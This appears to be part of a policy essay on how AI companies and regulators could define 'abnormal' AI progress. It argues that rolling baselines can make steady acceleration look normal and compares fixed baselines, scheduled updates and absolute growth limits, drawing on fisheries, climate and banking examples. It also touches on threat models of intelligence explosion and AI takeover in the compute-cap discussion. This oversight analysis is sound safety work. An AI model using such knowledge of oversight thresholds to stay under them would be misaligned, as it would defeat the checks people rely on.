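The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, stated that this model had not crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the pace test with models that do not exist yet. Suppose the current model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Anthropic expects the next model to make it 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic can then expect a doubling even though the current model has not produced one and may never do so. METR's estimates, which imply a factor of about 1.7, are consistent with this.

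A model's help may also take time to show up in the scores of later models, and dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. If he is right, the fast progress up to October came more from earlier models than from Mythos 5.2, and the scores available when Mythos 5.2 was released could show little about how much it would speed up research.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy attaches some obligations to models that cross the threshold. Its first commitment about competitors, for example, applies if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, so a declaration based on expected models can trigger it even if no current model qualifies. But assessing one model at a time could miss a doubling that several models, better tools and a larger staff produced together. Anthropic could correctly report in each system card that the model had not doubled the pace of research by itself, even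 after the company as a whole had done so.

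## Whether a rising baseline makes acceleration look normal

In its 2026 study, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If METR repeated the study in October 2027 with every date moved forward a year, twelve of the nineteen months in the new baseline would come from the fast period that the first study found. dprkay's charts imply a pace of roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after it, which would make the new baseline about 24 points a year. If Anthropic had sped up again by then, to 45 points a year, the slope ratio would be 1.9, the same as in 2026, even though its models would be improving three times as fast as in early 2025.

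### The worry as an argument

The worry behind this example rests on three premises:

1. The baseline is an average of recent progress, so it rises when progress speeds up.
2. Progress speeds up gradually.
3. The rule depends only on the ratio of the current pace to the baseline.

Whether the pace can grow without limit and never count as abnormal depends on what "gradually" means. The simplest case is a pace that grows by the same percentage every year. This is a strong assumption, since even a constant pace on a capability index corresponds to time horizons that double at regular intervals.

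Let the pace after t years be p·e^(gt), where p is the starting pace and g is its growth rate. If the pace doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. The baseline is the average pace over the last W years, which comes from integrating the pace over that window and dividing by W:

baseline = p·e^(gt) · (1 − e^(−gW)) / (gW)

Dividing the current pace by this baseline cancels p·e^(gt):

ratio = gW / (1 − e^(−gW))

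The formula doesn't depend on time, so the ratio is the same every year, however fast progress becomes. If the pace doubles every year and the window is two years, the ratio is 1.85, so a rule with a threshold of 2 never triggers, even though the pace is 32 times higher after five years. With a three-year window, the ratio is 2.38 and the same rule always triggers.

The formula assumes that the pace has been growing for at least as long as the window. If the pace was steady before it began to grow, the ratio climbs for W years and then levels off without overshooting, so the start of the acceleration doesn't trigger the two-year rule either. The table begins with a steady pace of 12 points a year.

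| Years since the acceleration began | Pace, points a year | Ratio, two-year window | Ratio, three-year window | Ratio, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 96 | 1.85 | 2.38 | 8 |
| 5 | 384 | 1.85 | 2.38 | 32 |

The fixed baseline triggers after one year and the three-year window after about 17 months. In general, a rolling baseline can reach a ratio of 2 only if the window is at least 2.3 times the pace's doubling time. A two-year window therefore never triggers under steady acceleration if the pace takes longer than about ten and a half months to double. For a five-year window, the limit is 26 months.

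### How the result depends on the details

The formula compares the pace at one instant with an average that runs up to that instant. Nobody can measure progress over an instant, so a practical rule would compare, say, the past year with the two years before it. This keeps the newest data out of the baseline. If the pace doubles every year, the gains over three successive years might be 12, 24 and 48 points. The third year's gain is 2.7 times the average of the first two, so the rule would trigger.

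Excluding the latest year from the baseline helps the rule detect more acceleration, but it still misses some. The pace can grow by up to about 61% a year while the ratio stays below 2. At 60% a year, the ratio is 1.97, even though the pace is ten times higher after five years.

A rolling baseline works even worse when the pace rises by a fixed amount each year. Suppose the pace is 12 points a year and then begins rising by 6 each year. With a two-year window running up to the present, the ratio of pace to baseline peaks at about 1.4 in the second year and then falls, so progress looks more normal as it gets faster. After five years the pace is 42, the baseline is 36 and the ratio is under 1.2.

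A rolling baseline eventually makes sudden accelerations look normal too. The bent line that Epoch AI fitted to its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. Against a rolling baseline of the previous two years, the new pace would have been nearly 1.9 times normal at first, 1.3 times normal a year later and normal by April 2026. That baseline would have fully absorbed the industry's largest measured acceleration of recent years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

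Safety rules are mostly about feedback loops, where the second premise may fail. Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers more and more, and warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The pace of progress would then grow at an increasing rate, and any rolling baseline would eventually fall too far behind to make the acceleration look normal.

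But the warning would come late. Suppose the pace after t years is 60 / (5 − t), so that it starts at 12 points a year, reaches 24 after two and a half years and would become infinite after five. No real pace becomes infinite, but the formula is a simple model of a runaway process. With a baseline fixed at 12, the rule triggers two and a half years before that point. With a two-year rolling baseline, it triggers less than ten months before, when the pace is already six times its starting value. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong for a feedback loop, because the rule does eventually trigger, though only after most of the time to prepare has passed.

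### When the baseline is the fastest past pace

Using the fastest sustained pace as the baseline doesn't help if progress keeps speeding up, because the latest stretch is then always the fastest. The baseline rises just as a rolling baseline would if its window were the shortest stretch that counts as sustained.

If that minimum is three model generations, and they take L years, the pace of each new stretch is e^(gL) times the pace of the one before. This ratio reaches 2 only if the pace doubles within the time that three generations take. If the pace doubles every year and three generations take 18 months, the ratio is 2.8 and the rule triggers. If the company shortens that time to six months, the ratio drops to 1.4, which is too low to trigger the rule. AI that helps a company build models faster may well shorten its generations too, which would make the rule harder to trigger just as it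 became relevant.

Anthropic avoids this problem by excluding periods of significant AI help from its record. Once that help begins, the record stops rising and works like a fixed baseline. Whether later acceleration looks normal then depends on that starting date. In the next example, the pace grows by half every year, from 12 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 27 in 2026, and the company completes three generations a year.

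| When AI's help became significant | Record pace before then | Pace needed | First year fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 12 | 24 | 2026 |
| Start of 2026 | 18 | 36 | 2027 |
| Start of 2027 | 27 | 54 | 2028 |
| Always judged to be not yet | Last year's pace | Twice last year's pace | Never |

Setting the date a year later delays the alarm by a year. A company that keeps waiting for better evidence that AI's help has become significant ends up in the last row of the table.

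Several baseline dates are defensible for Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Still, these two changes in pace suggest the start of 2025 and the start of 2026 as candidates.

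A stricter reading of "significant" would put the date later. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the company's concern about a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. The policy gives no definition that would rule out waiting until AI leads before calling its help significant, though nobody has proposed this and METR already credits AI with most of the recent acceleration.

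The spring of 2026 shows how much this could matter. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind Anthropic's first test of Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before it and by 28.8 after it. The later stretch contains three models, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so on one way of counting it covers three generations. The record part of the test requires almost 58 points a year if that stretch counts, but only about 31 if it is excluded because AI was already a significant help by then.

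The code figures favour leaving that period out of the baseline. But Anthropic and METR both attributed much of the period's gains to causes other than AI, which is a reason to include it. That reason is weak because the steep slope depends heavily on one model. The policy's wording does not settle the question.

AI can also raise the no-AI baseline indirectly. Suppose a company would progress at 12 points a year without AI, and AI's direct help adds another 12. The company also buys more chips because AI has made its researchers faster, as Tadepalli described, and these add 8, for a total of 32. Anthropic lists computing power among the "other factors" that it contrasts with automated research. If the company counts the chips' contribution in the no-AI baseline, the baseline is 20 and the ratio of total progress to baseline is 1.6. If it credits that contribution to AI, the baseline is 12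 and the ratio is 2.7.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

The idea of a baseline that moves with what it should measure comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes that lower level as its reference. Over a few generations, a species can almost disappear while no scientist sees more than a modest decline. People trying to restore the fishery then aim for a level that was already depleted.

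Pauly described how people forget, but a rolling baseline hides acceleration even from people who remember everything. An analyst using a two-year window may have ten years of scores on file, but the rule excludes eight of them. Better records would help against the syndrome but make no difference to the formula above.

Forgetting may still matter where a rule leaves room for judgement, as Anthropic's does with the word "significant". An engineer who joins the company in 2026 has never worked there without a model that writes most of the code. She may see that as the ordinary way to do research and count only something beyond it as significant help from AI. A company's staff could then gradually come to interpret its policy differently, even if the wording stayed the same for years. There is no sign that this has happened at Anthropic.

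Pauly's concern also differs in that his baseline was a level, the number of fish, while rules about abnormal AI progress compare rates. If capability rises by a steady 12 points a year, it gains 60 points in five years, but its pace never departs from a fixed or rolling baseline. Under a rule about pace, the reference level for capability moves up as capability grows, so only a rule about level can detect the accumulated gain.

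### Normal and acceptable

Another objection is moral rather than statistical. If a company takes extra precautions only when progress is twice as fast as usual, it seems to treat the usual pace as acceptable. But that pace came from competition, investment and the difficulty of the research, and nobody chose it because it was safe.

Fixing the baseline solves the statistical problem, but progress that counts as normal can still be too fast for safety work to keep up. Suppose a company's staff can test models and build safeguards for 20 points of progress a year, and its models have always improved by 25. The ratio is 1 on every baseline, yet after four years the safety work is 20 points behind. Conversely, if progress at a slow company doubles from 4 points a year to 8, it is abnormal by any of these tests, but staff with the same capacity could easily keep up.

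Some people in the debate over slowing AI down judge its pace by what society can cope with. Leicht writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up and may become too fast for its creators. On that view, progress can be normal and still be too fast. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, a definition that doesn't refer to past progress.

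A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also doesn't rely on defining a normal pace of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a plan for AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, however fast or slow progress had been by historical standards.

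The moral objection is hasty if it assumes that a definition of abnormal progress must also be a judgement of safety. METR separated the two when it reviewed Anthropic's July models. It found that the risk of catastrophe was low but that the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Anthropic's policy also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons based on what a model can do, regardless of the pace of progress, and it requires Risk Reports to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.

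How far this answers the objection depends on what else the policy requires when progress is normal. If a company has strong rules about capability level and uses pace only to decide when to look more closely, it has not endorsed the existing pace. If its most demanding duties begin only at twice the normal pace, it has in practice accepted any slower pace. Anthropic is in between. It must publish Risk Reports whatever the pace, but some duties, such as mandatory outside review, begin only at the threshold for automated research.

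### Reasons to let the baseline move

A baseline drawn from older models may describe a different technology. When Epoch AI gave reasoning models their own trend line, it got the best predictions on three of its four measures. This suggests that the pace of earlier models is a poor guide to what is normal now. A rule that still used that pace would mostly detect the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

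The same argument can also count against recent baselines. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. If growth did fall back to 3.3-fold a year and AI then doubled the pace, horizons would grow about 11-fold a year (3.3 × 3.3). Against a baseline of the tenfold years, this would not look like acceleration.

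A change of technology is therefore a good reason to reset the baseline once, on a date that analysts can defend, but not to move it forward every month. Even a single reset is risky if AI helped invent the new technology, because the new baseline would then include the faster pace that a rule about AI speeding up AI research should detect.

Defenders of a moving baseline can also point out that a rule that always triggers can't help staff tell whether progress is still speeding up. If progress settles at three times the pace of 2018–2024, a rule based on those years will trigger permanently, and staff may stop paying attention to it. This is a bigger problem for a rule used to decide when to investigate than for one that imposes a lasting duty, such as outside review, because the reason for the duty may last as long as the fast progress does.

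But a rule that never triggers carries no information either. In the table above, the two-year rule never triggers and the three-year rule always does, whether the pace is 96 points a year or 384. The problem is that both rules reduce the ratio to a yes or a no. The ratio is 1 at a steady pace, so a ratio that stays at 1.85 on a two-year window is a sign that the pace is doubling every year, even though it never crosses the threshold.

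Outsiders could notice this if a company published the ratio after every release. They would need several readings because one is too imprecise. If a single ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, a range as wide as METR's interval for Anthropic, the pace could be doubling as slowly as every 19 months or as quickly as every six.

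## Fixed baselines, scheduled updates and absolute limits

If AI progress accelerates steadily, a rolling baseline can rise with it, so that the acceleration never counts as abnormal. A rule about abnormal progress therefore needs some way to stop its baseline from rising. Scientists and bank regulators have had this problem for decades. Some fix the baseline, some update it on a schedule, some leave out abnormal years, and some let officials overrule the formula. Legislators could also avoid the problem by limiting the speed of AI progress directly.

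### Fixed and moving baselines for marine heatwaves

In 2016, Alistair Hobday and colleagues proposed what became the usual definition of a marine heatwave. The water has to stay warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year for at least five days, with the percentile calculated from a baseline period of about 30 years. If the baseline stays fixed, heatwaves become more common as the oceans warm, and some seas would eventually be in one nearly all the time. During the baseline period, 10% of days exceed the threshold. If temperatures follow a bell curve, that rises to 39% of days once the water has warmed by one standard deviation, and 76% after two.

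Dillon Amaya and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that the word would then lose its meaning. They wanted scientists to measure heatwaves against a baseline that moves with the warming, and to report the long-term warming separately. Other oceanographers prefer the fixed baseline because a species that cannot adapt within a few decades suffers from hot water whether or not such temperatures have become usual.

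Either baseline can be appropriate, depending on who must respond to the jump in capability. A moving baseline suits a company whose safeguards improve as fast as its models, because it identifies the releases that will still catch staff unprepared. A fixed baseline is the better guide when the number of evaluators and the time they need for each test stay the same.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, the dispute over heatwaves is about temperature levels, and everyone involved can see the warming on a fixed temperature scale, whereas the dispute over AI is about the change in pace, which nobody can measure as directly. Second, oceanographers can remove the warming trend from their data and study what remains, but a rule about AI speeding up AI research would lose its subject if it removed the trend in AI progress.

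### Scheduled updates and climate normals

Weather services describe a month as warm or wet by comparing it with a "normal", an average over 30 years. In 2015 the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, decided that countries should update their normals every ten years. The current ones, which cover 1991–2020, are what a farmer needs when choosing what to plant. The agency kept 1961–1990 as a permanent reference for measuring climate change. In 2022 the average temperature in the United Kingdom passed 10°C for the first time. It was about 0.9°C above the 1991–2020 normal and 1.7°C above the 1961–1990 one.

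A schedule would work better for AI than a continuously rolling baseline, but an update can stop an alarm even while progress is still accelerating. Suppose a rule uses the average pace over the past two years as its baseline, updates it every two years, and triggers an alarm when the current pace reaches double the baseline. If the pace doubles every year, the ratio is 1.85 on the day of an update, just as it would be with a rolling baseline. It passes 2 about six weeks later and reaches 7.4 just before the next update. That update returns the ratio to 1.85 and stops the alarm, although the pace has quadrupled since the previous update.

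This rule triggers at some point in each two-year period if the pace grows by more than about 26% a year. A two-year rolling baseline would trigger only if the pace grew by more than about 120% a year. Most of the side effect would be avoided if the company could not update the baseline during an alarm and had to publish the ratio against both the original and new baselines.

Scheduled updates cause fewer problems for climate normals than they would for AI baselines. Each update replaces only a third of the data in a 30-year average, while an AI baseline short enough to be relevant might be replaced entirely. Publishing new climate normals also doesn't end any duties, as a new AI baseline might. And an AI company can influence the baseline by choosing when to release a model, whereas a weather service cannot influence the weather. If the company knew that the baseline period ended in December,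 it could release its best model that month instead of in January, which would raise the baseline and make the following year's progress look slower.

### Leaving abnormal years out of the baseline

Excess deaths are the deaths in a period minus the expected number. Before the pandemic, a common estimate of the expected number was the average of the previous five years. For 2023, that average would have included the many COVID-19 deaths of 2020 and treated part of the pandemic as normal, so Britain's Office for National Statistics left out 2020 and went back one year further. The table applies three baselines to England and Wales, where officials registered 581,363 deaths in 2023.

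| Years in the baseline | Expected deaths | Excess deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 568,769 | 12,594 |
| 2017–2019, 2021 and 2022 | 553,835 | 27,528 |
| 2015–2019 | 532,077 | 49,286 |

Replacing the single year 2020 with 2017 more than doubles the estimate, and leaving out every pandemic year nearly doubles it again. The last figure has the cleanest baseline but isn't necessarily the most accurate, because the population grew and aged after 2019 and more people would have died in 2023 even without the pandemic.

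The Office for National Statistics changed its method in February 2024 to allow for this. Its new model estimates death rates by age, follows their trend and leaves out the periods that the pandemic affected most. For the whole United Kingdom in 2023, it gave about 11,000 excess deaths, compared with about 31,000 under the old method. The statisticians had to exclude the abnormal period and also estimate how the normal number of deaths would have changed in the meantime. The second correction was larger and went in the opposite direction.

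Anthropic's threshold has the same two parts, a record of past progress without significant AI help and an estimate of today's pace without it. The estimate is much harder to make for AI than for deaths. Demographers know how many 80-year-olds live in a country and roughly what share of them die in an ordinary year, but nobody knows how fast a laboratory would progress in 2026 if its staff had to write code without AI.

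The abnormal period is also harder to identify for AI than for COVID-19. Doctors record COVID-19 on death certificates, and the worst weeks are obvious in the figures, but AI's help with research grew gradually, so the first abnormal month is a matter of opinion. The pandemic's worst waves also ended, which gave statisticians new ordinary years to add to their baseline. If AI keeps helping with research, there will be no new ordinary years to add, and the baseline will become more and more out of date.

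### A trigger for banks that follows a trend

Bank regulators already have a rule that compares credit growth with its own trend. Basel III, an international agreement reached after the 2008 financial crisis, introduced the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and can draw on when a boom ends. To set the buffer, regulators start from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private debt to national income minus that ratio's long-run trend.

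The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a method that finds a smooth line through the data by minimising

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ · Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

Here yₜ is the ratio in quarter t and τₜ is the trend. The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the slope of the trend. The weight λ controls how much the second sum matters, and Basel III sets it at 400,000, which makes the trend very stiff. The filter is one-sided, so regulators fit it only to data up to the current quarter and use the last point of the trend line. They cannot know the future when they set the buffer, so a one-sided filter tests the rule on the information they would have had.

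A gap of 2 percentage points or less calls for no buffer. From there the buffer rises in a straight line until the gap reaches 10 points:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If debt is 126% of national income and the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide suggests a buffer of 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

Critics object that a long boom raises the trend. The filter penalises only changes in slope, so if debt climbs at a steady rate for long enough, the trend climbs with it and the gap shrinks. After the boom the trend stays high for years, and a new boom can begin while the gap is still negative. This happened in Britain, where the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the trend gave too much weight to the rapid credit growth before 2008. In November 2017 the Committee raised the buffer to 1% although the gap was well below zero.

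It could do this because the gap is only a guide. The Basel guidance tells regulators to use judgement and to explain their decisions publicly. Judgement allowed the British regulator to override a contaminated trend, but it can also let a regulator ignore an inconvenient warning, which is why the public explanation matters.

The sliding scale may be the most useful part for AI. If duties began at a slope ratio of 1.25 and rose linearly to their full level at 2, METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would trigger 87% of them, and it would matter much less whether the true figure was above or below 2.

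Economists chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 points by studying banking crises in many countries, using decades of quarterly data. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so regulators can't tell whether trouble begins at 1.5 times the normal pace or at 4 times. Regulators can also lower the buffer when a boom ends because debt falls, but an AI company still needs the stronger safeguards after progress slows because AI remains as capable as before.

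### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

A law could instead set a maximum rate of improvement. If a developer may add no more than 18 index points in any 12 months, the limit stays at 18 however fast progress has been.

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) would allow limits of this kind in the United States. Targeted News Service dates its release to December 2, 2026. The bill's House sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. They quote a clause that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to development inputs.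 CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The quoted clause gives no number, index or baseline, so CAISI could set either an absolute speed or a multiple of past progress. The word "specify" suggests that companies may propose the figures, and a company that chose its own bound could set it well above the pace it planned. The wording may still change, as Beyer said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

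Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. The public frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, models would gain 21 points before the first growth limit applied, far more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

An absolute limit in index points is also sensitive to rescaling, which changes the points but not the ratios. If a new version of the index makes each point 10% smaller, the same progress counts as about 10% more points, and a company could break the law only because the index was recalculated.

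Limits on capability growth also come late, because a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it. They can keep the model out of use but cannot prevent its creation. Limits on inputs apply earlier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than a fixed share of their computing power to make models more capable. Companies would also disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway feedback loop in AI research, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want the year used to negotiate something more durable.

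A cap on the share of computing power spent on such research weakens as companies grow. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by spending 64% of its computing power on this research. Under a 15% cap, it could use as much computing power for the research as before once its total had grown about 4.3-fold. If the total triples every year, as in Anthropic's policy example, that takes 16 months. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, though better algorithms would still let researchers do more with the same chips.

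### Amodei's call for slower progress

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His three-step plan calls for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step includes limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress".

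The plan gives no figure for those limits, in index points or any other unit. Amodei says development should be slow enough for work on preventing risks to keep up, but he rules out a complete halt to training. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but many different speeds could produce a delay of that length.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

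A waiting period before each new model can help build the next does not depend on a trend, because it limits how often the feedback loop can repeat. The loop can repeat at most four times a year with a 90-day wait, six with 60 days and 26 with 14 days. The limit matters more as development gets faster. A 14-day wait adds at most about 12% to the length of each round for a company that takes four months to build a model, but doubles it for one that takes two weeks. The wait does not limit how much capability each round adds.

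Estimates of the resulting delay are modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait throughout the same period by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates that 14-day waits over six more generations of models would add at most 84 days of delay, and calls the offer inadequate. His figure assumes no other progress during the waits, although Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model.

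The proposal also brings back the problem of choosing a comparison, because somebody has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable and which models to compare against. A company that improved its models in small steps might never have to wait. In his projection, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

### What a complete rule has to state

Any rule about abnormal progress is open to dispute unless it settles eight matters in advance. The table shows one reasonable set of choices for a rule about AI speeding up research at the hypothetical developer, whose models had been gaining 12 points a year and whose new model scored 160 when the trend predicted 154.

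| Choice | For the invented developer |
|---|---|
| Index version | The version in use when the rule takes effect. After any refit, evaluators rescore old and new models together |
| Models counted | Every model that sets a company record, including internal ones, dated from the day most staff could use it |
| Reference | The developer's own trend, with the industry frontier published beside it |
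| Baseline dates | The 24 months up to the release of the previous model, which scored 150 |
| Test | First, months ahead of trend for one model. Then the slope through the new model and the next two |
| Threshold | Three months ahead for an investigation, and a slope ratio of 2 for the full duties |
| Update procedure | At most every two years, after a public explanation, and never during an alarm. The original baseline stays in print |
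| Who decides under uncertainty | Outside evaluators calculate the ratio and its 90% interval. If the interval includes 2, the duties apply until a regulator rules otherwise |

The new model is six months ahead of trend, so the investigation begins at once. The full duties depend on the next two models, due after four and eight months. If they score 164 and 168, the developer has had a level jump and returned to its old pace. If they score 170 and 180, the pace is 30 points a year and the slope ratio is 2.5. The slope starts at the new model so that the 6-point jump doesn't count as a faster pace.

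The last row of the table matters more than it may seem to. If each score has a 90% interval of plus or minus 3 points, a slope fitted to three models over eight months has an interval of about plus or minus 6.4 points a year. A developer whose later models score 166.7 and 173.3 has a slope ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.2. The next table shows the chance that the full duties apply under three ways of handling such an interval, assuming the baseline is exact.

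| The full duties apply if | Chance when the pace has not changed | Chance when the pace has exactly doubled |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | Almost none | 5% |
| The central estimate is at least 2 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Any part of the interval reaches 2 | 7% | 95% |

A company that waits for proof will miss nearly every case in which its pace has just doubled. The invented rule catches almost all of them, but it also gives a false alarm in about one of every 14 tests when the pace is normal.

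Whoever holds that decision has a lot of power over the company and its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. Under its present policy, Anthropic judges whether it has crossed its threshold, and outside reviewers comment afterwards. Under the invented rule, the company can still argue that an alarm is false, but it has to persuade a regulator, and the safeguards stay in place while it tries.
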